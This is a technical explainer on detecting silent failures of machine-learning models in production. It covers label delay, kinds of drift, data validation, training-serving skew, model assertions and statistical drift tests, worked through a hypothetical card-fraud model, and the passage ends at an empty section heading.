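# Detecting Failures of Machine Learning Models in Production Software

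## How machine learning models fail in running software

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to example data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to score payments. Language models, which generate text, answer customers' questions and write code. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, define production as the setting where a product or service is available to its intended audience. In production, the model is one part of a larger system. Data pipelines prepare its inputs, servers run it, and an application turns its outputs into actions such as blocking a card.

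A machine learning model can answer every request on time and in the right format and still be wrong. A *silent failure* is a wrong or degraded output that raises no error, crash or warning. Most of the 30 practitioners surveyed in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) named silent failures among their main problems. A *detector* is a component that reads signals from a running model and reports suspected failures. Engineers also call detectors monitors, supervisors, guards or guardrails.

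### A fraud model with late answers

Suppose that a typical card company runs a model that scores a million payments a day for fraud risk. The company approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes this three-way split as more typical of financial institutions than a single cut-off. The company learns the correct answer for a past prediction, called its *label*, about 60 days after the payment. This wait is the *label delay*.

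Sixty days is a cautious figure. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real fraud system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Disputes can take longer. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a complaint), as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes, so the wait has an upper limit.

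Some labels never arrive. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical 10,000 fraudulent payments through a card network. The network declines 4,000 of them, so no one finds out whether they were fraudulent. Another 2,000 go unreported because the amounts are small or the bank absorbs the loss. A further 1,500 labels have not arrived when the team next trains its model, and about 200 of the 2,500 that have arrived are wrong. The remaining 2,300 or so correct fraud labels over-represent the frauds that are easiest to spot and quickest to report.

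Which labels are missing matters as much as how many. If the delay is unrelated to the model or the label, accuracy measured on the available labels is only out of date. It is also biased if the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, as they do when it blocks a payment. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) draws this distinction. For the card company, a fault that starts this morning will have affected about 60 million payments before this morning's labels arrive.

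### Why ordinary monitoring misses these failures

Operations teams watch latency (how long a response takes), availability, throughput, crashes and error rates. These measures track whether a response came back and how fast. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. For example, a fraud score of 0.03 for a stolen card takes as long to compute as the correct score of 0.97, and both arrive with HTTP status code 200, the standard code for success.

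Sometimes the same mechanism that worsens a system's decisions also keeps its latency and error rate normal. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a decision system with a limit of 100 to 150 milliseconds per request. Under heavy load, the lookups that supplied some of its inputs slowed down, so a timeout skipped them and sent the request to a simpler model with partial data. Skipping the lookups kept latency within its target and the error rate low, but decisions got worse. Engineers could see this only by matching the latency spikes to separate records of decision quality, such as how often people overrode the system.

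People find many of these failures by looking at the output. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of the gap is because many of the generative services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. But in 14.5% of the incidents that the researchers examined in depth, the main symptom was "invalid inference", meaning that the service returned a bad result without any error.

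*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over about eight weeks in a single system, a personal assistant with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks. The incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and people discovered roughly 70% of them by reading what the assistant had sent. Wu selected incidents for being silent, so these figures show how such failures end but not how common they are.

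*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) estimates how common these failures are and defines blindness to them. A measurement is blind to a class of failures if it produces a value indistinguishable from a healthy one while the system is failing, and no other signal flags the discrepancy. The blindness is *incidental* if the available signals would reveal the failure but the team has not set up the right measurement. It is *structural* if no function of the available signals could separate the failing state from the healthy one. More monitoring of the same signals can fix only incidental blindness.

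Bajaj collected 36 verifiable public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and similar sources, and classified 19 of them (53%) as silent. In these, no alert fired, and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were silent, but none of the four infrastructure failures were.

The 53% figure supports the claim that silent failures make up a large part of the public record, but it is not a failure rate for deployed models. It comes from a small sample that one independent researcher collected and labelled by hand. A second annotator checked 20 incidents, but only for the class of failure. All five failures of evaluation systems count as silent by definition, and without them the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources favour severe cases, and one incident, the British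 Post Office's Horizon scandal, involved ordinary accounting software. The collection also cannot include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

### The kinds of failure

*Broken input data* is the most mundane kind of failure, and possibly the most frequent. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, and data integrity faults were the dominant failure across the sessions. One practitioner investigated a drop in a model's throughput and found that a feature (an input value that a pipeline computes for the model) was arriving empty. Another team noticed after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

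*Training-serving skew* occurs when the live system prepares data differently from the training code, even though the data may be complete. The card company's training code might average a card's spending over 30 days, while the live code averages its last 30 payments. Both numbers look reasonable, and for many cards they are close.

Other failures start in the world outside the software. *Drift* is any change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs, outputs or outcomes, and engineers look for it by comparing current data with *reference data*, meaning the training data or a trusted past period. Write x for the inputs and y for the correct output. Three kinds of drift differ in which part of the relation between x and y moves:

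- In *covariate shift* the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes and P(y|x), the chance of each correct output given the input, stays the same. The card company signs up an airline, and large foreign payments become common, though each such payment is no more likely to be fraudulent than before.
- In *label shift* the frequencies of the correct outputs, P(y), change and P(x|y), the inputs typical of each output, stay the same. A data breach puts more stolen cards into circulation, thieves use them just as they always did, and fraud rises from two payments in a thousand to four.
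- In *concept shift* the relation P(y|x) itself changes. Thieves learn that small grocery purchases get through, and a pattern that used to indicate an honest customer now often indicates a stolen card.

The boundary between label shift and concept shift is less clear than their definitions suggest, because P(y|x) also changes under label shift, by Bayes' rule. When fraud doubles in the example above, a payment that used to have a 10% chance of being fraudulent has about an 18% chance. This change depends only on the new fraud rate, so a team that knows the rate can correct the scores. Knowing the rate is not enough to correct for concept shift, which is also the hardest of the three to detect. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* observes that, until labels arrive, concept shift is detectable only if the inputs change too. Deng proves a general version of this limit. If the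 missing labels are unrestricted, any record of past inputs, scores and matured labels is consistent both with all the automated decisions being correct and with all of them being wrong. Any guarantee about current errors therefore needs an assumption about how fast things change.

Drift does not always harm a model's performance. For example, spending rises every December, but a fraud model may still work well. A *harmful shift* is drift that lowers the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance. Practitioners who spoke to Leest and colleagues found shifts easy to detect but struggled to tell technical failures from benign changes.

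A model can fail on a single request while the stream of requests as a whole looks normal. An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike the model's training data, such as the first payment from a type of terminal introduced after training. A *crafted input* is one that somebody has altered to make the model err. In the research literature, the alteration is often an image change too small for a person to notice, but a thief who varies the amount and delivery address until a payment goes through is doing much the same thing.

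Language models can also fail by producing *fabricated answers*. In 2023, a New York attorney filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. Bajaj uses both as examples of output that looked valid to everyone who handled it.

An *agent* is a system in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, calling other software to do so. In a *failed agent run*, an early mistake can pass through every later step and produce a result that looks coherent. One multi-step system that Pandey describes matched a client to the wrong record, which was nearly identical to the right one, then fetched that record's profile and correctly applied the risk rules to it, and each step passed its own checks. In the assistant that Wu studied, a logging bug saved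 an error page instead of news items, and the language model turned it into a confident report of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A *serving fault* is an error in the hardware, software or configuration that runs a model, which changes the model's outputs even though its trained weights are sound. Chen and colleagues report that faulty processors at Microsoft produced gibberish, and serving faults have also degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a less obvious case, which they found while testing a gateway, the software that passes requests to language models. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back. The second write overwrote the first, so parts of the conversation were lost. Every request still returned status 200, the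 code for success, and the researchers noticed the fault only because a test of conversational consistency gave unexpectedly low scores.

### What a detector measures, and how often it is right

Every detector has an input signal, a score computed from that signal, a threshold for the score, and an action that follows when the score crosses the threshold. One of the Microsoft monitors that Chen and colleagues reproduce takes the record of a service's calls to other services as its signal and computes the share that failed over the past 60 minutes. When that share crosses 4%, the monitor marks the service as unhealthy and opens a high-severity incident. A detector for the fraud model could use the share of payments that lack a merchant country as its score. Its action might be a *fallback*, which is what the software does instead of using a flagged prediction. Here, the software could apply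 a set of fixed rules or send the payment to an analyst.

Four quantities describe how well a detector works. The *false alarm rate* is the share of healthy cases or periods that it flags. *Missed failures* are those it does not flag, usually given as a share of all failures. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are right. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a failure and the alarm.

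A detector with a low false alarm rate can still have poor precision when failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of the fraud model's outputs are wrong, and that a detector catches 95% of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the good ones. On a day with a million payments the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Correct outputs | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
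| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 59,000 alarms, 9,500 are right, a precision of about 16%. If a share π of outputs is wrong, the detector catches a share r of them, and its false alarm rate is f, then precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). When failures are rare, (1 − π)f dominates the denominator, so lowering f raises precision far more than raising r does. Catching every wrong output would raise precision only to about 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%, and cutting the rate to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

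Published papers do not always use these definitions. Chen and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of 11.0% for monitors of generative AI services, but they mean the share of alarms that were false, so the monitors' precision was 89%. That is far above 16%, probably because finding outright errors in an hour of pooled calls is much easier than judging each output separately.

When precision is low, people spend attention on false alarms. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, respondents reported that alert thresholds were difficult to set and that monitoring caused alert fatigue. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. Pooling more data before each decision can reduce both, but it delays detection, and the card company processes about 42,000 more payments in each extra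 hour. One team in the focus groups of Leest and colleagues acts on a shift only when several signals change together, for instance when a feature has more empty values and the predictions also change. This gives the team fewer false alarms, but it will miss a failure that changes only one of the signals.

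## Rule checks on input data and predictions

*Data validation* means checking data against a set of stated expectations, called a *schema*, before a model uses the data. For each feature, a schema can specify the data type, the allowed range or list of values, the share of values that may be missing, and how old the newest record may be. These checks need no labels, so the card company can run them on this morning's payments, two months before it learns which were fraudulent.

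Much current practice comes from two systems, one built at Google and the other at Amazon. Breck and colleagues (2019) describe Google's system in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) present Amazon's system, Deequ, in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*. They call its rules "unit tests" for data, after the small automatic tests that programmers write for pieces of code.

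### From statistics to a blocked batch

Validation usually runs on a batch, such as an hour or a day of records. The software first computes statistics for each feature: the share of values present (its *completeness*), the minimum, maximum and mean, and the number of distinct values. Deequ can update these statistics without rereading old data. For completeness, it stores the total number of records and the number of non-missing values, then adds the counts from each new batch.

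An engineer can write the schema, or a tool can infer it from past data. If a column has no missing values in the sample, Deequ suggests a rule that the column must stay complete. If some values are missing, Deequ estimates a confidence interval for the share of values present and uses the lower end as the minimum share required. For a column with few distinct values, it suggests a list of allowed values.

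The software then compares each new batch with the schema. Some rules refer to earlier batches instead of fixed limits. In an example from Schelter and colleagues, a video service gets a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past mean, and an error if more than four.

When a rule fails, the software can block the batch, repair it or alert someone. Data producers at Amazon could halt publication when Deequ found an anomaly. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a more common practice, in which a job writes a table, reports success and makes the data visible, and a check on a sample finds the fault only after other systems have read the data. Repair is riskier than blocking because replacing a missing value with a default can hide the fault from every later check. Deequ does not attempt repairs. A live payment cannot wait for an engineer,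 so a payment that breaks a rule goes to the fallback, and an alert tracks the number of such payments.

### A change from euros to cents

Suppose the payment gateway team changes the amount field from euros to cents without telling anyone. A payment of €42.50 now arrives as 4250. On a typical day, the median payment is €30, the largest is €25,000, and 4% of payments exceed €250. The daily median has a standard deviation of €2, so a limit of three standard deviations allows medians from €24 to €36.

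| Check on the amount field | Usual day | After the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is a number | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Value is present | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Value is zero or more | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Newest record is under five minutes old | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Value is at most 25,000 | 100% | 96% | Fail |
| Median of the batch is between 24 and 36 | 30 | 3,000 | Fail |

The first four checks test only whether the data have the right form, and data in the right form can still be wrong. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a red product whose colour field contains "blue". The maximum of 25,000 works only because it is close to the real data. A maximum of ten million, set to be safe, would not have flagged anything. Such loose limits are common, which is one reason *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) calls schema validation "necessary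 but not sufficient".

The choice of statistic matters more when the fault affects only some of the data. If one payment processor, with 5% of the traffic, switches to cents, the median hardly moves, but a mean that is usually €50 rises to about €298. However, a few very large genuine payments also move the mean. The company would do better to compute the statistics for each processor separately, or to compare the sum of the amounts with the total in its accounting system. The second check would detect the fault however few payments had changed units, provided that the two totals normally agree.

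### Where the rules come from, and how they age

An inferred schema describes past data, including patterns that arose by chance. Schelter and colleagues tested Deequ's suggestions on records of 5,180 Twitter users, inferring rules from 10% of the records and applying them to the rest, where most held. The list of allowed languages failed because the sample contained no speakers of rarer languages such as Turkish and Hungarian. That failure also led the researchers to a real error in the data, two spellings of the same language code. Deequ also suggested that no two users could have posted the same number of messages, which makes no sense as a rule. A second model, which predicts from a column's name whether its values should be unique, rejected that rule but also rejected a correct one for screen names. The researchers therefore expect a person to review the suggestions.

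Even a correct schema becomes outdated. If the card company starts to accept a new currency, the list of allowed currencies rejects good payments until someone updates it. Shankar and colleagues suggest limits that move with the data, such as the mean of the last seven days plus or minus a set number of standard deviations. These limits need less maintenance, but a failure can shift them enough that later bad values pass. In the example above, the median of 3,000 is 1,485 standard deviations from the weekly mean on the first day, and the alarm fires. On the second day, the previous week contains six values near 30 and one of 3,000, which gives a mean of 454 and a standard deviation of 1,039. Another median of 3,000 is then only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean and passes. Unless the team removes flagged days from the baseline, it gets only one alarm, even if the fault lasts for weeks.

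Tools for these checks are widely available. Naveed and colleagues describe TensorFlow Data Validation, Google's open-source tool, as offering mature support at production scale, and according to TensorFlow's guide, it can create a schema automatically from the data. Adoption is more uneven. In focus groups run by Leest and colleagues, participants in five of the seven sessions mentioned tracking the share of missing values for each feature, but participants in only two mentioned written rules for a feature's allowed values.

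Language models now help to write rules. According to *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026), the validation tools Soda and Great Expectations can both draft rules from a description in plain language. The paper adds that people still do most of the work of turning a requirement into a running check, and that the language model approaches are not yet reliable enough. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) automates the whole process. A statistical step picks out typical records, a language model proposes rules from them, and generated code applies the rules, so the language model does not have to read every cell. On ten datasets from a benchmark called REIN, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of errors found into one number from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.59 to 1.00.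 It beat eight other methods on nine of the ten datasets. LeDQER, the system in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026), comes with test tables that contain labelled errors. Tests on such tables measure how well a rule finds wrong cells today, but not whether the rule will still be right after the business changes.

### Comparing served features with training features

A change of units may affect only one of the two places where the company computes features. Suppose the live service reads the gateway's feed directly, while the training code reads a warehouse table that converts the amounts back to euros. Every batch of training data then passes validation, but the live model receives amounts a hundred times too large. This is training-serving skew, one of the challenges Breck and colleagues name for their system.

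The most direct way to detect it is to compare the two versions of the same record:

1. When the live service scores a payment, it logs the payment's identifier, the time and the exact feature values that it gave to the model.
2. The training code later computes the features for the same payments.
3. A job joins the two sets by identifier and compares them value by value, with a small tolerance for rounding.
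4. The job reports the share of mismatches for each feature and alerts the team if the share is above a limit.

In this case every amount differs by a factor of exactly 100, which also points to the cause. The comparison can detect subtler skew too, such as a 30-day average confused with an average of 30 payments, because the job finds each card on which the two averages differ. The job can run on a sample of the traffic. With a 1% sample, or 10,000 payments a day, a mismatch that affects one payment in a thousand turns up about ten times a day.

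The training code has to compute each feature from the records available at the time of the payment. If it uses records that arrived later, the job will correctly report mismatches, because the live model can never have those records. The comparison can't detect an error that both versions share. For example, if the warehouse also switches to cents, every pair will match even though the values are wrong.

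A team can avoid this kind of skew by training on the logged features, as Meta does in the pipelines that Shankar and colleagues describe. Those pipelines retrain their models every few hours or days, often before engineers have found and fixed a broken feature. The next model then learns from the broken values, and it still passes its test because the held-out data are broken in the same way. When the engineers repair the feature, performance drops again because the model has adapted to the broken values.

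### Fewer alarms from thousands of features

Rules that check each feature separately produce more false alarms as the number of features grows. If a feature's daily mean follows a normal distribution and the team sets its limits at three standard deviations, a healthy feature raises a false alarm on 0.27% of days. That is about one false alarm a day for a fraud model with 300 features, and 54 a day for a model with 20,000. Real data have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true numbers are probably higher.

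Engineers at Meta used a rule that sent an alert whenever a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts. Some engineers improved precision by tuning the threshold by hand, but this took too much work to keep up. Most of the alerts reflected real changes in the data, but the model did not depend enough on the affected features for its predictions to get worse.

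Shankar and colleagues built GATE to flag only the days on which broken data would harm the model. It stores a short summary of each *partition*, here one day of data, and compares summaries instead of raw records:

1. For each feature, GATE computes six statistics: completeness, mean, standard deviation, number of distinct values, share of the most frequent value, and a measure of how far the whole distribution has moved since the day before.
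2. It converts each statistic to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its mean over the previous seven days.
3. It groups features that tend to move together and averages the sizes of their z-scores within each group. Three features that record whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds then count roughly as one.
4. It measures the distance between today's averages and those of the most similar healthy days in the past, and raises an alarm if the distance is unusually large.

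Comparing today's data with individual past days, instead of a long-run average, lets a Saturday match earlier Saturdays. Grouping the features also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. In one case, a model had performed badly for several days, and most of its more than 10,000 features had at least one anomalous statistic. The most anomalous group was mostly audio features, which led the engineers to a bug in the app's sound.

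The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 features. They counted a day as a failure if the model's error rose, its probabilities became unreliable or users' click rate fell by more than a set amount. The main baseline was an earlier method by Redyuk and colleagues, which also compares daily summaries but treats every feature separately and does not adjust for time. The researchers set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the failures, then compared precision. GATE's precision was 2.9 times the baseline's on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second, an average of 2.1 times.

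The gain was smaller on the second dataset because between 44% and 59% of its days were failures, depending on the definition, so a detector that flagged every day would have been right about half the time. The first dataset is more like most of Meta's pipelines, but it contains only about five failures under the strictest definition. The gain is believable because it held under all three definitions of failure, but the factor of 2.9 could easily have been 2 or 4 in another month. GATE also needs at least a week of data before its alarms are informative.

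Because GATE averages z-scores within groups, it could miss a fault in one important feature that belongs to a large group. If one feature in a group of 20 has a z-score of 15 and the others have 0.5, the group's average is about 1.2, which looks normal. GATE would probably detect the change to cents, because a fraud model has many features derived from the amount and they would all move together.

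### Rules on predictions

Rules can also check the model's predictions. The simplest rules set limits on totals. Suppose the fraud model usually blocks 0.3% of payments, or about 125 an hour. After the change to cents, ordinary purchases look enormous and the share rises to 5%, or about 2,100 an hour. A rule that the share must stay below 1% would catch this within the hour, even if nobody had thought about units. It would also fire during a real wave of fraud, so someone has to look at the payments before switching anything off. Six of the seven focus groups in the study by Leest and colleagues tracked the share of positive predictions, but only two mentioned a written range for how common positive cases should be.

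Other rules check whether a model's outputs make sense together. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) defines a *model assertion* as a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is, with zero meaning that it found none. One example in the paper concerns a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, in heart recordings. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for a diagnosis, so the assertion fires when the model's answer changes from one class to another and back within 30 seconds. At least one of those answers is probably wrong, but the assertion does not identify which.

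The researchers wrote six assertions, none longer than 60 lines of code, and checked 50 random alarms from each by hand:

| Assertion | Alarms that were real model errors |
|---|---|
| Heart rhythm changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| A person's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a TV news scene | 100% |
| Three detected vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Camera and laser sensor disagree about a vehicle | 98% |
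| A vehicle vanishes from a video and returns at once | 96% |
| A vehicle appears in a video only for a moment | 88% |

These are high figures for detectors that need no labels, though 50 correct alarms out of 50 are still compatible with a true precision of about 94%. The news footage also came from segments already known to be problematic, which makes a correct alarm more likely. The assertions also found errors that the model made with high confidence, which is more useful in practice. Some wrong vehicle detections had higher confidence than 94% of all detections, so a detector that looks for low-confidence predictions would have missed them.

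An assertion can sometimes correct an error as well as detect it. If a model detects a car in the first and third of three consecutive video frames but not the second, software can fill in the missing detection from the other two. Kang and colleagues used corrections of this kind, with no human labels, to retrain their video model on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the assertion for vanishing vehicles. The model's score on a standard measure of detection quality, which runs from 0 to 100, rose from 34.4 to 49.9.

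Kang and colleagues did not count the errors that set off no assertion, so the precision figures leave them out. Their rules came from mistakes that people had already noticed, such as the flickering cars the researchers saw in their own videos and the sensor disagreements that a self-driving car company reported to them. The card company could write a similar rule that two nearly identical payments on the same card, a minute apart, must not get scores as far apart as 0.03 and 0.97. But if thieves find a new kind of purchase that the model scores at 0.03 every time, the rule never fires because the scores are consistent.

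## Tests for change in the data stream

Rule checks catch values that somebody thought to forbid. They can miss the covariate shift after the card company signs up an airline, because every payment is still valid. A drift detector can catch this shift by comparing a *window* of live data, such as the last hour, with reference data and computing how far apart the two distributions are.

The detector can find different changes depending on the reference data it uses. If the reference is the training data, a lasting change keeps raising alarms until someone replaces the reference. If the reference is last week's data, the alarms soon stop, as they do with moving limits, and a gradual drift may go undetected because the data changes little from one week to the next. A team can run both comparisons.

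### One feature at a time

Banks commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI). Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace it to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. An analyst divides a feature's range into bins and compares the share of cases in each. If bin j holds a share q_j of the reference data and p_j of the live data, then

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j)

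Suppose the card company sets four bins for the payment amount so that each holds 25% of the reference payments. This week the shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

| Amount | Reference | Live | Difference | ln(live / reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
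| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.228 |

Lewis suggested taking no action below 0.10, investigating between 0.10 and 0.25, and considering a new model above 0.25, so a PSI of 0.23 calls for an investigation. The two factors in each product always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. The logarithm gives more weight to large proportional changes. The shares of the lowest and highest bins both changed by 15 percentage points, but the highest contributes almost twice as much because its share fell by a factor of 2.5. If a bin is empty in one of the two datasets, PSI becomes infinite, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) note in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Software can avoid this by replacing zero with a small number, but the PSI then depends on that number. With 0.0001,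 one empty bin that used to hold 10% of cases adds 0.69 to the PSI.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (KS) needs no bins. For every value z, it takes the share of cases at or below z in each dataset, F_ref(z) and F_live(z), and its statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_live(z)|

In the example, the cumulative shares at the bin edges are 25, 50 and 75% in the reference data and 40, 70 and 90% in the live data, so D is at least 0.20. With a very large reference set and n live cases, D exceeds about 1.36/√n in 5% of healthy windows. This threshold is about 0.19 for 50 payments and 0.0014 for a million. The test needs values with a natural order, so it works for payment amounts but not for merchant countries.

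### All the features at once

Suppose the shares of large payments and foreign payments stay the same, but the large payments are now mostly foreign. Tests on single features will miss this change. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect it because it compares whole records. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits MMD to Gretton and colleagues (2012). It defines MMD as the largest gap, over a family of smooth functions, between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other.

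The software doesn't have to search through these functions. It uses a *kernel*, a formula that gives a similarity near 1 for two almost identical payments and near 0 for two very different ones. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = (average similarity of two reference payments) + (average similarity of two live payments) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference payment and a live one)

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If they are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the result is 0.18. To test whether 0.18 is larger than chance would explain, the software pools the payments, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the result, repeating this many times. The share of random splits that reach 0.18 is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this large if nothing has changed. The amount of computation grows with the square of the window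 size. Two windows of 1,000 payments contain about two million pairs. Two windows of a million contain about two trillion, so the card company would have to use a sample.

A classifier can also do the comparison. The idea is to train a second model to tell old data from new, which should be impossible if nothing has changed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the steps:

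1. Label the reference cases 0 and an equal number of live cases 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

If nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy on n test cases has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For 10,000 test payments this is half a percentage point, so accuracy would exceed 50.8% by chance in about 5% of such comparisons. The classifier also helps to explain an alarm. The payments it most confidently labels as new are typical of the change, and its feature weights show which inputs it used to distinguish them. The team has to leave out timestamps and running numbers, because these separate any two windows even when nothing else differs, as Oda (2026) notes in *What Changed?*.

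A flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more payments for training, which leaves fewer for the test and makes the measured accuracy noisier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab got good results with a small neural network. It detected the difference between conference papers on Bayesian methods and papers on deep learning in every trial, with 216 test cases, and raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials that compared Bayesian papers with each other.

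### Detectors that follow the error rate

Tests on inputs cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so some detectors use labels to track the model's errors. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) presents the best known of these, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). After i labelled cases, DDM computes the error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). Whenever p + s reaches a new low, it stores the current p and s as p_min and s_min. When p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, DDM issues a warning and starts to collect cases. When p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, it declares drift and trains a new model on the cases collected since the warning. If the error rate falls back first, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

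Suppose a model has been wrong on 1% of its first 10,000 labelled payments, and its error rate then jumps to 5%. The warning comes after about 250 more payments and the alarm after about 500, so the new model starts with only the 250 or so payments in between to learn from. If the same jump comes after a million payments, the alarm takes about 5,000 more, because p is an average over the whole history and each new error changes it less when that history is long.

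ADWIN (adaptive windowing), introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007), deals with this problem by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent values, such as 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction. As new values arrive, it tries splitting the window at different points. If the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window grows while the error rate is steady, which makes the estimate of that rate more precise, and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà also prove bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. ADWIN works on any stream of numbers, so the card company could also run it on the fraud scores, without labels.

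Tests of these detectors have given conflicting results. Gama and colleagues tried DDM on a stream in which the two classes swap places, and it reduced a neural network's final error rate from 49% to 2%. It also raised no alarm on census data, where the researchers expected no drift. But when Oda ran DDM at its default settings on simulated streams of 20,000 cases, it raised an alarm in 80% of the runs that contained no change. One likely cause is that a lucky run early in the stream sets the stored minimum, p_min, too low, so an ordinary error rate then looks like a rise. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms in the same tests, but it missed 60% of the concept shifts in a benchmark called SEA, where the boundary between the classes moves slightly.

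Every detector that relies on labels is slower to detect a change when the labels arrive late. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 and then 2,000 cases, his own detector found the concept shift exactly 1,000 and 2,000 cases later.

### Testing the model's own outputs

In 2018 there was little evidence on which test to use for images and other data with thousands of dimensions. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early comparison in *Failing Loudly*, mostly on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They added noise to the images, rotated, shifted and zoomed them, altered them to fool a classifier, or removed many of the images of one class. They applied most of these changes at several strengths and to 10, 50 or 100% of the images. They then tested for differences between the old and new images in the raw pixels, in several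 compressed versions of the images, and in the outputs of a model trained to classify them. They also trained a classifier to tell old images from new.

| Method | Shifts detected with 50 images | With 500 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's class probabilities | 47% | 65% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 26% | 47% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 22% | 44% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 11% | 42% | 67% |

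Testing the model's own outputs gave the best results overall, partly because the model reduces 784 or 3,072 pixel values to ten probabilities. The researchers therefore needed only ten tests and could use a less strict threshold for each. Training had also made the model ignore pixel variation that has little to do with the class. In theory, the method should detect label shift, a change in the class frequencies, because such a change also alters how often the model predicts each class. It worked for many other shifts too. The method is practical because a team with a working classifier already has the detector. The card company could run a single KS test on its fraud scores each hour.

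A test on a model's outputs misses changes that cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a loan model in which a shift in one feature raises applicants' predicted risk and a shift in another lowers it, so the average hardly changes. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes testing for changes in how much each feature contributes to the predictions. In the loan example, the contributions of both features would change, even though their sum hardly would.

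### How often healthy data raise an alarm

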